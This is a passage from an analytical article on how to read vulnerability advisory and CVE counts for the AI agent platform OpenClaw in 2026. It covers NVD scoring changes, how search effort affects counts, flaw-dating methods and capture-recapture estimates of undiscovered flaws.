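| 15 April | 470 | Advisories since 31 January | Suwansathit and colleagues |
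| 30 April | 535 | Published advisories since 10 January | Steinberger's post |
| 30 April | 1,309 | All reports since 10 January, including rejected ones | Steinberger's post |

In mid-February there were 73 advisories and 5 CVE records for the same product. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them comes from the delay in assigning CVE numbers. The five records match the five earliest rows in Gamblin's tracker. By 11 March there were 81 CVE records and 255 advisories, about a third as many CVE records as advisories.

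Totals also depend on the starting date. Suwansathit and colleagues begin on 31 January and Steinberger on 10 January. Any advisories from those three weeks would be in the larger total only, so subtracting 470 from 535 doesn't give the number of advisories for the second half of April. Counts can also differ within a single paper. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the first coordinated audit as 73 advisories in their text and 190 in a table.

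Undated totals are worse, because readers can't tell which day they belong to and so can't use them to compare security over time. Radical Notion, for example, gives 680 CVE records for all of the project's products together, and vuln.today's *Openclaw* gives 551. *OpenClaw*, a page on a Chinese vulnerability site, gives 449 in its heading and 428 in its text. The same page describes OpenClaw as threat-intelligence software for corporate security teams, which suggests that nobody checked the text.

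Some authorities group several advisories into a single notice. BSI's *WID-SEC-W-2026-1005* (2026), from the German cybersecurity office, covers several OpenClaw advisories of 7 April. Counting German notices would therefore give a far smaller total than counting the advisories inside them. The safest way to compare an earlier total with a later one is to count both from the same list with the same rules.

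### What changed at the NVD on 15 April 2026

Severity scores need the same care as the counts, because midway through OpenClaw's first year NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record. This analysis, which NIST calls enrichment, adds a severity score, a weakness type and a machine-readable list of affected products, which scanning tools use to find vulnerable software. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but the CVE Program published 48,171 that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same quarter of 2025. NIST's vulnerability database has a staff of 21, according to The Record's *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge* (2026).

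Flaws in the KEV catalogue, federal software and critical software still get priority, and NIST aims to enrich KEV entries within one business day. It is unclear whether OpenClaw counts as critical software as defined by a 2021 executive order. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* defines critical software to include programs with direct or privileged access to computing resources, and an agent with a shell seems to fit that. But the product categories in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) start with identity management, operating systems and container environments, which suggests the order was meant for infrastructure. NIST finished analysing CVE-2026-41335 on 28 April, so the new rules didn't immediately exclude OpenClaw.

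NIST labels records outside the three groups "Not Scheduled". It warns that these flaws may still have a significant impact on the systems they affect, and it invites users to request an analysis by email. NIST also applied the label to its whole backlog of records published before 1 March 2026, whatever their severity. That includes any of the tracker's 35 OpenClaw CVEs from before that date that NIST had not yet analysed. In data downloaded through the NVD's programming interface, the label appears as "Deferred".

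NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score to the assigner's, and the two can differ. Under CVSS 3.1, VulnCheck scored CVE-2026-28475 at 4.8 ("medium"), while NIST scored it at 3.7 ("low"). The scores differ only because VulnCheck judged that an attacker could alter a little data and NIST judged that an attacker could alter none. Many later flaws will have only the assigner's score.

A chart of average severity can show a false trend if it uses NIST's score where there is one and the assigner's score everywhere else. Even if nothing about OpenClaw's flaws has changed, they will seem to get worse after April if assigners tend to score higher than NIST, and less severe if assigners tend to score lower. One flaw isn't enough to show which is the case, but an outsider can find out by averaging the difference between the two scores across the OpenClaw records that have both.

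The simplest way to keep severity scores comparable is to use one scorer and one version of CVSS for the whole period, which in practice means the assigner's 3.1 score. The tracker's severity column mixes 3.1 and 4.0 scores. For example, it lists CVE-2026-28475 at 6.3, which is its 4.0 score. Advisories without a CVE number have only the maintainers' rating, so they need a separate chart. Weakness types also depend on who assigns them. NIST picks from a shortened list, while assigners can use the full one, so a shift in the mix of weakness types after April may come from the change of analyst.

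The NVD and the CVE Program may both change further. In August, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that NIST had asked the public how to modernise the database, with comments due by 13 October. On 22 September CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program, published a framework for better CVE records (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). The framework set no targets, and in November experts told IT Pro that little would change in the short term because the proposed measures had no deadlines. So 15 April remains the date to mark on a chart, but anyone who repeats the exercise in 2027 should check both programmes again.

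### Saving a copy

Entries in these databases can change after publication. NIST last modified its entry for CVE-2026-28475 on 17 June, more than three months after the record came out. Anyone can propose changes to the severity or affected versions listed in GitHub's database, and GitHub's staff publish the edits they accept. According to NIST's *CVE FAQs*, the NVD keeps a public change log for every CVE, so an outsider can reconstruct what an entry contained on an earlier date. A project's own advisory page, or a tracker that overwrites itself every hour, may not keep such a history.

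The archive should contain the raw downloads with the date and time, the search terms, and a list of every entry removed, with the reason. It should also include the project's security policy as it stood that day, because the grounds for rejecting a report changed during 2026. With those files, a second person can reproduce the total, and a vendor that disputes it can point to a specific row.

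## What a rise or fall in advisory counts shows

An outsider with a clean, dated list can count advisories by month and see whether the number is rising or falling. The count depends on how hard people searched as well as on how many flaws there were to find, so a fall doesn't prove the product is more secure, though the vendor will call it progress. In OpenClaw's case, the amount of searching has changed a lot within weeks.

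### Flaws, effort and findings

The basic relation is a multiplication:

new findings = remaining flaws × chance of finding each flaw per unit of effort × effort

Effort means skilled searching, by people or by AI tools. It can be measured in reviewer-weeks, each equal to one competent person searching for one week. Suppose a product has 400 flaws, and each reviewer-week has a 0.1% chance of finding any given flaw. In the first quarter reviewers put in 200 weeks and find 400 × 0.001 × 200 = 80 flaws. The maintainers fix all 80 and add no new ones, so 320 remain. In the second quarter interest fades, and reviewers put in only 100 weeks and find 320 × 0.001 × 100 = 32 flaws. The vendor can truthfully announce that findings fell by 60%, but the product started the second quarter with only 20% fewer flaws than the first.

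If reviewers had instead put in 400 weeks in the second quarter, they would have found 128 flaws. The same product, with fewer flaws than before, would have looked 60% worse. (The multiplication slightly overstates the findings, because reviewers sometimes find the same flaw twice. Allowing for that, the 80 and 32 become about 73 and 31, which doesn't change the lesson.)

The chance of finding a flaw also changes with the tools used. Zhang, Li and colleagues at the University at Buffalo measured this on OpenClaw in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). They wrote new rules for two code-scanning programs, Semgrep and CodeQL, to catch mistakes typical of agent platforms, and tested them on 217 published OpenClaw flaws that they had not used when writing the rules. CodeQL's standard security rules caught 13.8% of the flaws, and the new rules caught 75.1%. For Semgrep the figures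 were 21.7% and 66.8%. A team that switched rules in CodeQL would therefore have caught about five times as many of these flaws in the same code. The gain per hour of work is smaller, because the new rules also flag a lot of harmless code that someone has to check by hand.

After someone finds a flaw, they have to report it and the maintainers have to publish an advisory before it is counted. A change in either step can raise or lower the count even when the software and the search for flaws stay the same.

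### OpenClaw's rate from January to May

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M divide their 470 advisories into three waves, starting on 31 January. Zhang and colleagues count 602 published advisories from the same day to 15 May. Subtracting the 470 leaves 132 for a fourth period.

| Period in 2026 | Days | New advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 17 | 73 | 4.3 |
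| 17 to 28 February | 12 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 46 | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 April to 15 May | 30 | 132 | 4.4 |

The last row combines two teams' totals, so small differences in what they counted could change its figure slightly. The project's own total of 535 for 30 April fits well between the two teams' totals.

In late February the advisory rate nearly tripled. An increase in searching explains this much better than changes in the software alone, which would have had to triple the number of findable flaws in about two weeks. That is hard to believe even for a project that moves this fast. By mid-February OpenClaw had about 200,000 stars and its founder had just joined OpenAI, which brought it to the attention of many security researchers. Publication delays probably contributed too. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the second wave of advisories arrived while the maintainers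 were still merging patches from the first, and advisories are dated by the day they are published. If the maintainers cleared a backlog in late February, it would look like a burst of new flaws.

The fall in March is harder to explain. The backlog may have run out. The maintainers added exclusions to the security policy with version 2026.2.22, so they could reject more reports. Reviewers may also have already found the easy flaws, which is the explanation a vendor would prefer.

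The fall in the advisory rate can't be due only to there being fewer flaws left to find. Suppose that effort stayed constant from mid-February and that developers added no new flaws. The rate fell by 57%, so the number of flaws remaining in the middle of the third wave should have been 43% of the number remaining in the middle of the second. The maintainers had published about 148 advisories by the middle of the second wave and about 347 by the middle of the third, which implies a starting stock of about 500 flaws. But they had published 602 by mid-May and were still adding more than four a day. So developers were introducing new flaws, or the searching or the publishing had changed. Probably all three happened.

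The same paper's February snapshot of 190 advisories falls between the totals at the end of the first wave (73) and the second (223). It probably dates from around 26 February, when the total, growing by 12.5 a day, would have passed 190.

The date matters because the paper uses the snapshot to show how the mix of advisories changed. The code that decides which commands may run accounted for 46 of the first 190 advisories (24%) but only 31 of the next 280 (11%), while the messaging adapters' share rose from 18% to 30%. Counts by component still depend on how much effort reviewers put into each one, so the drop may mean that the repairs to the command checks worked, or only that reviewers moved on to the adapters.

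### After mid-May

No later public total is comparable. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest later figure, 629 OpenClaw advisories in GitHub's database on 23 September, but it counts only advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed. The earlier total of 602 came from a full list, so subtracting it from 629 would give a misleading 27 new advisories in 131 days, an apparent fall of 95%.

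CVE records continue for longer, but they come out in batches. The Chinese site's *OpenClaw* page listed 581 CVEs by late July. Its newest 30 entries all date from 12 or 16 June and cover flaws the maintainers had fixed in versions from 2026.4.7 to 2026.5.27. By mid-October vuln.today listed 695 CVEs, including flaws in the skills registry and a Windows component. At least 20 of those records came out on 26 September, most for flaws fixed in versions 2026.7.1 and 2026.8.1. As with the March batch, the publication dates show little about when people found or fixed the flaws.

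The published totals don't show whether OpenClaw's advisory rate rose or fell after May, so a claim about the second half of 2026 needs a new count from the project's own advisory page.

### What makes people search

A product's fame is the obvious cause of a rise in its advisory count. Steinberger writes in OpenClaw's April post that "Every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy", and Gooding notes that the number of reported issues can grow quickly once researchers start a systematic review.

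One company's search for flaws can noticeably change the advisory count. AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, ran its system on OpenClaw for about two weeks in February. *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* reports that AISLE found 15 of the first 73 advisories, or 21%. The next most productive reporter found nine. If AISLE had worked on something else and nobody had found the same flaws, the first row of the table would show 58 advisories, or 3.4 a day instead of 4.3. OpenClaw would have looked safer, though the flaws would still have been there. The paper's author, Fort, is AISLE's co-founder and was advertising its product, but the advisories are public and name their finders, so anyone can check the credits.

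Efforts to find flaws can also resume after a quiet period. An AI-assisted audit of OpenClaw confirmed 24 more flaws in September, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

The best record of how the effort spent looking for flaws changes is from curl, the file-transfer tool, because its founder Daniel Stenberg writes about nearly every report it receives. curl used to run a bug bounty, which Stenberg describes in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) as offering money so that people will spend time and energy looking for flaws. Then language models made it easy to write a report without finding anything. One report in the slides described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

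Reports became more frequent after the payments ended, even though people had less incentive to search. One arrived every 50 hours on average in 2025 and one a day by this spring, according to *Nödrop*, an interview with Stenberg in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. The poor reports had mostly gone. Stenberg wrote in April, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), that 15 to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI reports began. That is about one confirmed flaw a week. Almost every reporter was using AI, and the tools had become good enough to find real flaws.

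Publicity then pushed the count up further. On 11 May Stenberg blogged that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found a single vulnerability in curl. According to AISLE's *AISLE Discovers 6 CVEs in curl* (2026), the post prompted a wave of research that ended with 18 CVEs in one release, the most in the project's history. SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* reports that one of the 18 had been in the code since March 2001. For those 25 years, curl's advisory count omitted this flaw and so made curl look safer than it was.

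The flood also affected the maintainers, who need hours or days to assess each report. In July curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a while to relieve its security team, so a low count of reports for that month would reflect the pause. A flood of poor reports can also lower the count of advisories, because maintainers who are busy rejecting them take longer to publish the real flaws.

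Curl's experience in August is the strongest warning against reading too much into a period with few reports. Other AI systems had searched curl and reported nothing more. According to AISLE's press release (2026), AISLE then submitted 29 findings, of which the maintainers accepted 28 as valid, with 24 CVEs among them. These flaws were already in the code when the other tools found nothing more. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October that curl was receiving about ten reports a day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting. On 5 November Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single message. Stenberg remarks in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that if curl hadn't asked, someone else would probably have found and reported them.

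Searching for security flaws has also increased across the software industry. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, counted high and critical CVEs from 21 large organisations such as Microsoft and Red Hat. Before April 2026, when Anthropic announced an early version of Mythos, the monthly record was about 490. The total was about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise to models that make flaws easier to find and says that greater interest in looking may explain another part. Staff-reviewed advisories in GitHub's database have also risen, reaching 10,492 for 2026 by 23 September, against fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. Segal and colleagues find that this growth is broad and that OpenClaw contributed only 6% of it.

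An outsider can compare the vendor's advisory count with this background. If advisories for similar products tripled over the same months and the vendor's stayed level, that is modest evidence in the vendor's favour, provided that researchers hadn't lost interest in the product. It would be unfair to hold a doubling against a vendor in a year when advisories for similar products rose that much.

Nobody publishes reviewer-weeks, but an outsider can collect rough substitutes for them:

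- the number of different people credited in advisories each month, and how many advisories each of them found;
- the total number of reports, including rejected ones, if the vendor discloses it;
- the dates of known audits, bounty changes and large AI scans;
- any period when the project stopped or restricted reporting.

A fall in advisories is meaningful evidence of better security if the number of active finders held steady, but it shows very little if finders left over the same period.

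### OpenClaw against LangChain and Ollama

Comparisons between products have the same problem. In *Dangerous by Default* (2026), SecDim, a company that sells secure-coding training, compared OpenClaw with two popular AI packages. LangChain is a library for building applications on language models, and Ollama runs such models on the user's own computer. SecDim found about 20 CVEs for LangChain since October 2022 and about 15 for Ollama since November 2023, or roughly one every two months for each. It found 104 advisories for OpenClaw in the 18 days from 2 to 19 February, and concluded that LangChain's rate was 200 times lower.

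The ratio of 200 comes from dividing OpenClaw's 100 *advisories* a month by LangChain's 0.5 *CVEs* a month. These counts aren't comparable, because most OpenClaw advisories in February had no CVE number. SecDim's own table lists 28 CVEs for OpenClaw. The ratio changes a lot depending on which count and time window you use.

| What is counted for OpenClaw | Per month | Multiple of LangChain's 0.5 CVEs |
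|---|---|---|
| SecDim's rounded "100+" advisories | 100 | 200 |
| 104 advisories in 18 days, scaled to a month | 176 | about 350 |
| 28 CVEs in 18 days, scaled to a month | 47 | about 95 |
| 5 CVEs in the 18 days ending 18 February | 8 | about 17 |

A like-for-like comparison gives a multiple of about 95, but it depends heavily on the window's dates. The March copy of the *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* lists 23 CVE records dated 19 February. That is the day the records were published, though SecDim describes them as 23 vulnerabilities reported in a single day. Moving the window back by one day removes all 23 and cuts the multiple to 17.

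SecDim also points out that neither LangChain nor Ollama had 100 CVEs in its first month. Neither did OpenClaw, whose first month ended in December 2025. The earliest CVE record in the tracker is from 1 February 2026, but some of the flaws were older. For example, CVE-2026-28456 affects versions from 2026.1.5 onwards, so it had been in the product since early January, when hardly anyone was checking.

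SecDim attributes OpenClaw's higher CVE count to its design rather than to the attention it attracted. It argues that LangChain was also the fastest-growing project of its kind, yet collected fewer CVEs in its lifetime than OpenClaw did in 18 days.

That argument doesn't work, because popularity is a poor measure of how hard people searched for flaws. LangChain grew rapidly in 2022 and 2023, when finding a flaw still took a skilled person's time. OpenClaw became famous in 2026, when a company like AISLE could scan it with an AI system in two weeks. LangChain also took a year to reach 90,000 stars, while OpenClaw passed 200,000 within weeks. LangChain's advisories come from over three years, including many quiet months, while OpenClaw's come from one of the busiest periods in its history.

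SecDim's argument about the kind of flaw is stronger. Ollama has no shell, so the worst outcome SecDim sees for it is a stolen model or a crash, whereas OpenClaw's worst flaws let an attacker take over the user's machine and connected accounts. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish libraries such as LangChain, where the developer decides what the finished program may do, from ready-made agents with full access to the user's machine. It's reasonable to expect more serious flaws in these agents. So design probably explains part of the gap, and most of the difference in severity, but SecDim's figures can't show how much.

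Settling the question would take a controlled search, in which one team spends the same number of hours on each product with the same tools and reports its findings per hour. One detail from Suwansathit and colleagues suggests how design might affect the count. Thirteen OpenClaw advisories describe essentially the same mistake. The adapters for different messaging apps identified trusted people by a display name or username, which can change hands, instead of a permanent account number. Each adapter had its own version of the check, and Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function would have prevented all thirteen. The duplicated checks are a real design weakness, and they also mean that one mistake adds thirteen to the count.

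Security specialists have complained about such comparisons for a long time. Steve Christey and Brian Martin, who both worked on large vulnerability databases, gave a talk on the subject at the Black Hat conference in 2013 called *Buying Into the Bias*. They described four kinds of bias in vulnerability statistics, and the OpenClaw record has an example of each:

- *Selection*: researchers choose which products to examine, as AISLE did in February.
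- *Publication*: only some of what they find becomes public, and the maintainers' policy affects how much.
- *Abstraction*: databases differ in what they treat as one flaw, so the display-name mistake could be one entry or thirteen.
- *Measurement*: severity scores vary with the scorer and the version of CVSS.

Comparing a product's current and past advisory counts on a single list avoids most of the abstraction and measurement problems. Selection bias remains, because researchers' interest in the product changes from month to month.

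### When severity or exploitation tells more

The share of advisories that are serious can be a better guide than the total number, because it depends less on how much reviewers search. If reviewers divide their time between serious and minor flaws as before, doubling their hours doubles the findings of both kinds and leaves the serious share unchanged. A falling share would then mean that serious flaws had become scarcer relative to minor ones.

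curl shows the value of looking at severity. Forty-five vulnerabilities in one email sounds alarming, but Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of them low and one medium. In mid-February, by contrast, about two thirds of the credits that Fort lists for OpenClaw advisories were for flaws rated high or critical.

High-severity flaws did not become a smaller share of the advisories for OpenClaw's Gateway between February and April. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 high-severity advisories among the 40 for that component in their February snapshot (33%) and 47 among the 121 in April (39%). Critical advisories are too few to show whether security improved. At most three of OpenClaw's first 73 advisories were critical (4%), compared with 14 of 535 (2.6%) by the end of April. That drop could easily be chance, because at the later rate a batch of 73 would contain about two critical advisories, and three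 would not be unusual.

The mix of severities is misleading when reviewers change what they look for. Professional researchers who want attention go after the worst flaws, whereas an automated scanner also reports every small one. Running a scanner on a product could therefore lower the share of serious advisories even if no serious flaw had been fixed, so an outsider should check the number of high and critical advisories as well as their share. The maintainers may also have become stricter or more lenient in their ratings, so it helps to have one person re-rate a sample of advisories from each period without seeing the dates.

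Counts of flaws that attackers have used are closer to what customers care about, and they don't depend much on how many researchers are looking. They are most useful for vendors with a long history of attacks, such as makers of operating systems or office firewalls. For these vendors, a fall from 20 exploited flaws a year to five would be hard to dismiss, although the attackers may have moved to an easier product.

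The number of flaws known to have been attacked is usually too small to show whether a young product has become more secure. vuln.today's notes on OpenClaw's September flaws mention no known attacks, and SC Media reports no confirmed exploitation of curl's 18. If the count starts at zero, a later zero can't show improvement. Attacks on a personal assistant running on a home computer may also go unnoticed, since there's often no security team to investigate. A rise is more informative than a zero. If several flaws in a product enter CISA's KEV catalogue after months with none, customers should take it as bad news even if the number of advisories is falling.

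## Estimating whether fewer flaws remain and fewer are added

Advisory counts record when people found flaws. An outsider judging whether a product has become more secure also needs to know when developers added each flaw, because the number of remaining flaws falls only if developers remove old ones faster than they add new ones.

### Dating flaws from version ranges

The security tracker for NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists an OpenClaw flaw in versions from 2026.3.22 up to, but not including, 2026.6.6. A check meant for trusted senders also accepted the identifier of a whole WhatsApp group, so people with less authority could do things reserved for trusted senders. Going by the dates in the version numbers, the flaw was in the product for about 76 days.

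Another flaw that NixOS lists lasted longer, 127 days, from version 2026.1.20 to 2026.5.27. The results below cover 20 of the tracker's OpenClaw entries, all fixed in versions dated 18 May to 9 June.

| First affected version | Flaws | Days in the product |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2026 | 4 | 42 to 127 |
| May or June 2026 | 9 | 3 to 26 |
| Not given | 7 | Unknown |

At least nine of the 20 flaws entered the product after Steinberger's 30 April post about how OpenClaw got safer. So developers were still adding flaws, which the advisory count alone couldn't show. But these 20 flaws are not a random sample and cover only three weeks of fixes, so they don't show whether developers were adding flaws more slowly than in February.

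The version ranges aren't fully reliable. A "first affected version" may only be the earliest version anyone tested. In two of the 20 entries, the title and the description give different fixed versions.

The missing dates are a bigger problem. For example, GitLab's *Exec approval display truncation could hide the command being approved* (2026) gives the affected range as "All versions before 2026.5.18", which, read literally, dates the flaw to November 2025. The median lifetime of the 13 dated flaws is 17 days, but if the other seven had all been there from the beginning, the median for all 20 would be 59 days. Treating every undated flaw as original also favours the vendor, because it makes recent code look cleaner than it is.

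### Tracing a flaw through the code history

When the record gives no first version, an outsider can look for it in an open-source project's history:

1. Find the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed the flaw. The advisory or the OSV database often links to it.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. Run the "blame" command in Git, the version-control program, on the code just before the fix. It shows which commit last touched each line.
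4. Read that commit. If it only moved or reformatted the code, go further back.
5. Find the first release that contains the commit responsible.

Researchers have automated these steps in a family of programs called SZZ, after the initials of the original inventors.

The first obstacle is finding the commit that fixed each flaw. Zhang and colleagues could not do this for 130 of their 602 OpenClaw advisories (22%). That is a good result by general standards. By late March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which looks for flaws in AI-written code, had scanned 46,831 advisories for all kinds of software, and only 24% came with a fix.

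The second obstacle is a fix that only adds lines, such as one that adds a missing permission check. There is no deleted line to trace, so the program's result is a guess based on nearby lines. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, found that 329 of 1,542 fixes in nine large C and C++ projects only added lines. The share could well be higher for OpenClaw, where missing checks are common.

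Chen and colleagues also measured how well the tracing works. They worked out by hand which versions each of 1,128 flaws affected, then ran 12 tools on the same flaws. No tool got the exact list of versions right for more than 45% of the flaws, and combinations of tools stayed below 60%. When each version was scored separately, the most accurate tool found 77% of the affected versions, and 79% of the versions it flagged were affected. So a tool can get the exact release wrong and still be roughly right about how long the flaw lasted.

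Tracing each flaw by hand took about half an hour, and the two annotators, each with eight years' experience, initially disagreed on 12% of the flaws. At that speed, one person would need about six weeks to trace the 472 OpenClaw advisories with a known fix, or a little over a week for a sample of 100.

Newer tools use language models. *MAS-SZZ* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that first work out the cause of the flaw and then trace the relevant lines of code back through the commit history. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes D-SZZ, which identified affected versions better than earlier programs. The researchers also used it to find version ranges in the NVD that seem wrong.

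Some flaws have no single starting date. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a study of 3,663 flaws, reports that on average at least four commits contributed to each one. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues handle this by calculating two dates for every flaw, one from the oldest repaired line and one from the newest, and checking whether their conclusions hold with both. An outsider should do the same, because using only the newest line makes flaws look younger than they are, so the developers appear to be adding more of them.

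Georgia Tech researchers have traced OpenClaw flaws this way to find out whether AI wrote the faulty code. Their Vibe Security Radar follows each fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw, looks for signs of an AI coding tool, and has a language model check that the commit really caused the flaw. One of the researchers, Hanqing Zhao, told the trade news site The Register by email that OpenClaw seemed to be largely AI-written, but that the team could confirm only about 20 cases among more than 300 advisories because most traces of AI use had been removed (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). Such tracing also shows when each flaw was introduced, which could show whether OpenClaw's developers are adding fewer flaws.

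### Old and new flaws in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), asked whether software gets more secure with age. They studied 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, over 7.5 years. They compiled 140 flaws from the project's security page and four public databases, and searched the code history by hand for the release that introduced each one. When in doubt, they chose the earliest possible date.

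They then separated the flaws already present in the first release they studied, version 2.3 of May 1998, from those that came later. The first group had 87 flaws, 62% of the total. No new flaw can join that group, so it can only shrink, and if people keep searching equally hard, they should find fewer of its flaws over time. The total number of flaws need not fall this way, because new code keeps adding more.

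In Ozment and Schechter's study, reports of original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The drop is too large to be chance, but it came slowly, since half of the original flaws found took at least 2.6 years to surface. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. This estimate is rough because only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data well.

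The study found less about newly added flaws. To compare releases fairly, it counted only flaws found within four years of each release, because people have had less time to find flaws in recent releases. The rates ranged from 0 to 21 flaws per million new or changed lines, but most releases had fewer than ten flaws, which is too few to establish a trend.

Shi and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both products had become more secure, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. A vendor can therefore be right that fewer flaws remain even if its programmers make as many mistakes as before.

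The weak point is measuring how much effort people put into finding flaws. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no data on how many people were searching OpenBSD or how skilled they were.

### How long flaws live

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied the time from a flaw's introduction to its repair. They argue that this measure depends less on how hard people search than a raw count of flaws does. They collected 5,914 CVEs with known fixes from 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. The average lifetime was about four years, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL.

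The method estimated when each flaw was introduced by averaging the dates of all the commits that "blame" pointed to, rather than trying to find the exact commit. Commits that it pointed to more often got more weight. The estimate for a single flaw was often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out over many flaws. Tested against 1,171 flaws with known origins, the method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. An earlier method that used only the most recent commit underestimated it by 347 days.

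Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the flaws developers repaired rose by about 43 days a year. They think it more likely that developers kept adding flaws at a similar or higher rate as the code got older than that they added few new flaws while reviewers worked through the old ones. A vendor could present the rise as good news by giving the second explanation. But if that were true, recent flaws would have become rarer relative to old ones, and instead the whole distribution of ages stretched while keeping the same shape.

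More hopefully, they found that flaws were younger on average than the code as a whole. In some projects, such as Chromium, the gap was widening, as one would expect if the oldest code were slowly running out of flaws. So an outsider who sees the average age of a product's flaws rising should compare it with the average age of its code before drawing a conclusion.

### How far this applies to OpenClaw

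Those methods suit old software that changes slowly. At least 61% of the lines in the last OpenBSD release that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in 7.5 years. OpenClaw, by contrast, had more than 80,000 commits on GitHub by 26 August 2026, about 290 a day since its first version.

That speed affects the count of original flaws, because developers who rewrite a file may delete a flaw that nobody had noticed. The count then falls without anyone finding the flaw or publishing an advisory. This is an improvement only if the new code has fewer flaws than the code it replaced.

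Lifetimes are also hard to compare. The median for the dated OpenClaw flaws is 17 days, compared with 2.6 years for OpenBSD, but no OpenClaw flaw repaired in June 2026 could have been more than about seven months old. The sample excludes flaws that developers added in May and nobody found by June, so the short lifetimes partly reflect which flaws people find first.

The averaging method of Alexopoulos and colleagues has a margin of error of about 395 days for a sample of 20 flaws, which is longer than OpenClaw has existed. The errors should be smaller in a project with only a year of history, but the team tested the method only on C and C++ code, and OpenClaw is mostly TypeScript. Tracing a sample of flaws by hand would be safer.

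Comparing old and new flaws does work for OpenClaw, over a shorter period. An outsider could take the last release before the hardening that the vendor describes and check whether each flaw in a later advisory was already in that release. To see whether developers are adding fewer flaws, the outsider could count the flaws introduced in each month's releases that people found within 60 days of release. A fall from 40 for March to 20 for June would support the vendor's claim if a similar number of people were searching in both periods. The latest two months can't be counted yet because their 60 days aren't over.

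No study published by early December 2026 appears to have estimated whether fewer flaws remain in an agent platform and fewer are being added. Most of the research on OpenClaw sorts flaws by type or location. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), for instance, classified 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues by type of weakness. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that repairs took 37.3 days on average in programs that connect agents to outside tools. But it counted from the public report, so its figure shows how quickly maintainers react, not how long the flaws had been there. The best starting point is probably the data of Zhang and colleagues, who saved the faulty code as it stood just before the fix for 446 OpenClaw advisories.

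### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the frogs. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested applying this method, called capture-recapture, to software flaws. The formula is

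N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of flaws that two teams find, m is the number that both find, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose two teams search the same version of an agent platform. One finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 6 of the flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 6 = 120. Together they found 30 + 24 − 6 = 48 different flaws, so about 72 remain unfound.

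The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 180 with four flaws in common and 80 with nine. Geer recommends a version of the formula that corrects for small samples, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives about 110 here. It is sensible to quote a range and to distrust any estimate based on an overlap of two or three flaws.

The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The software stays the same between the two searches. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) notes that the usual models assume nothing enters or leaves the population in between. If the maintainers fix the first team's 30 flaws before the second team starts, the overlap will be zero and the formula can't give an answer.
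- One team's findings don't affect the other's. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), a paper on counting patients, warns that this independence is often doubtful and that a wrong assumption about it biases the result.
- Every flaw is equally easy to find.
- Both teams agree on what counts as one flaw, so that they can match their lists.

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet now that most people searching for flaws use AI. Two teams with the same model and similar instructions will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. The overlap will be too large and the estimate too low, so the product will look safer than it is. If the teams above had 15 flaws in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 48, and only nine flaws would seem to remain. Differences in how hard flaws are to find also lower the estimate, because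 both teams find the easy ones. AISLE's August findings in curl showed that agreement between tools can be misleading.

The opposite error occurs when the teams divide the work. If one examines the Gateway and the other the plugins, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the estimate will be far too high.

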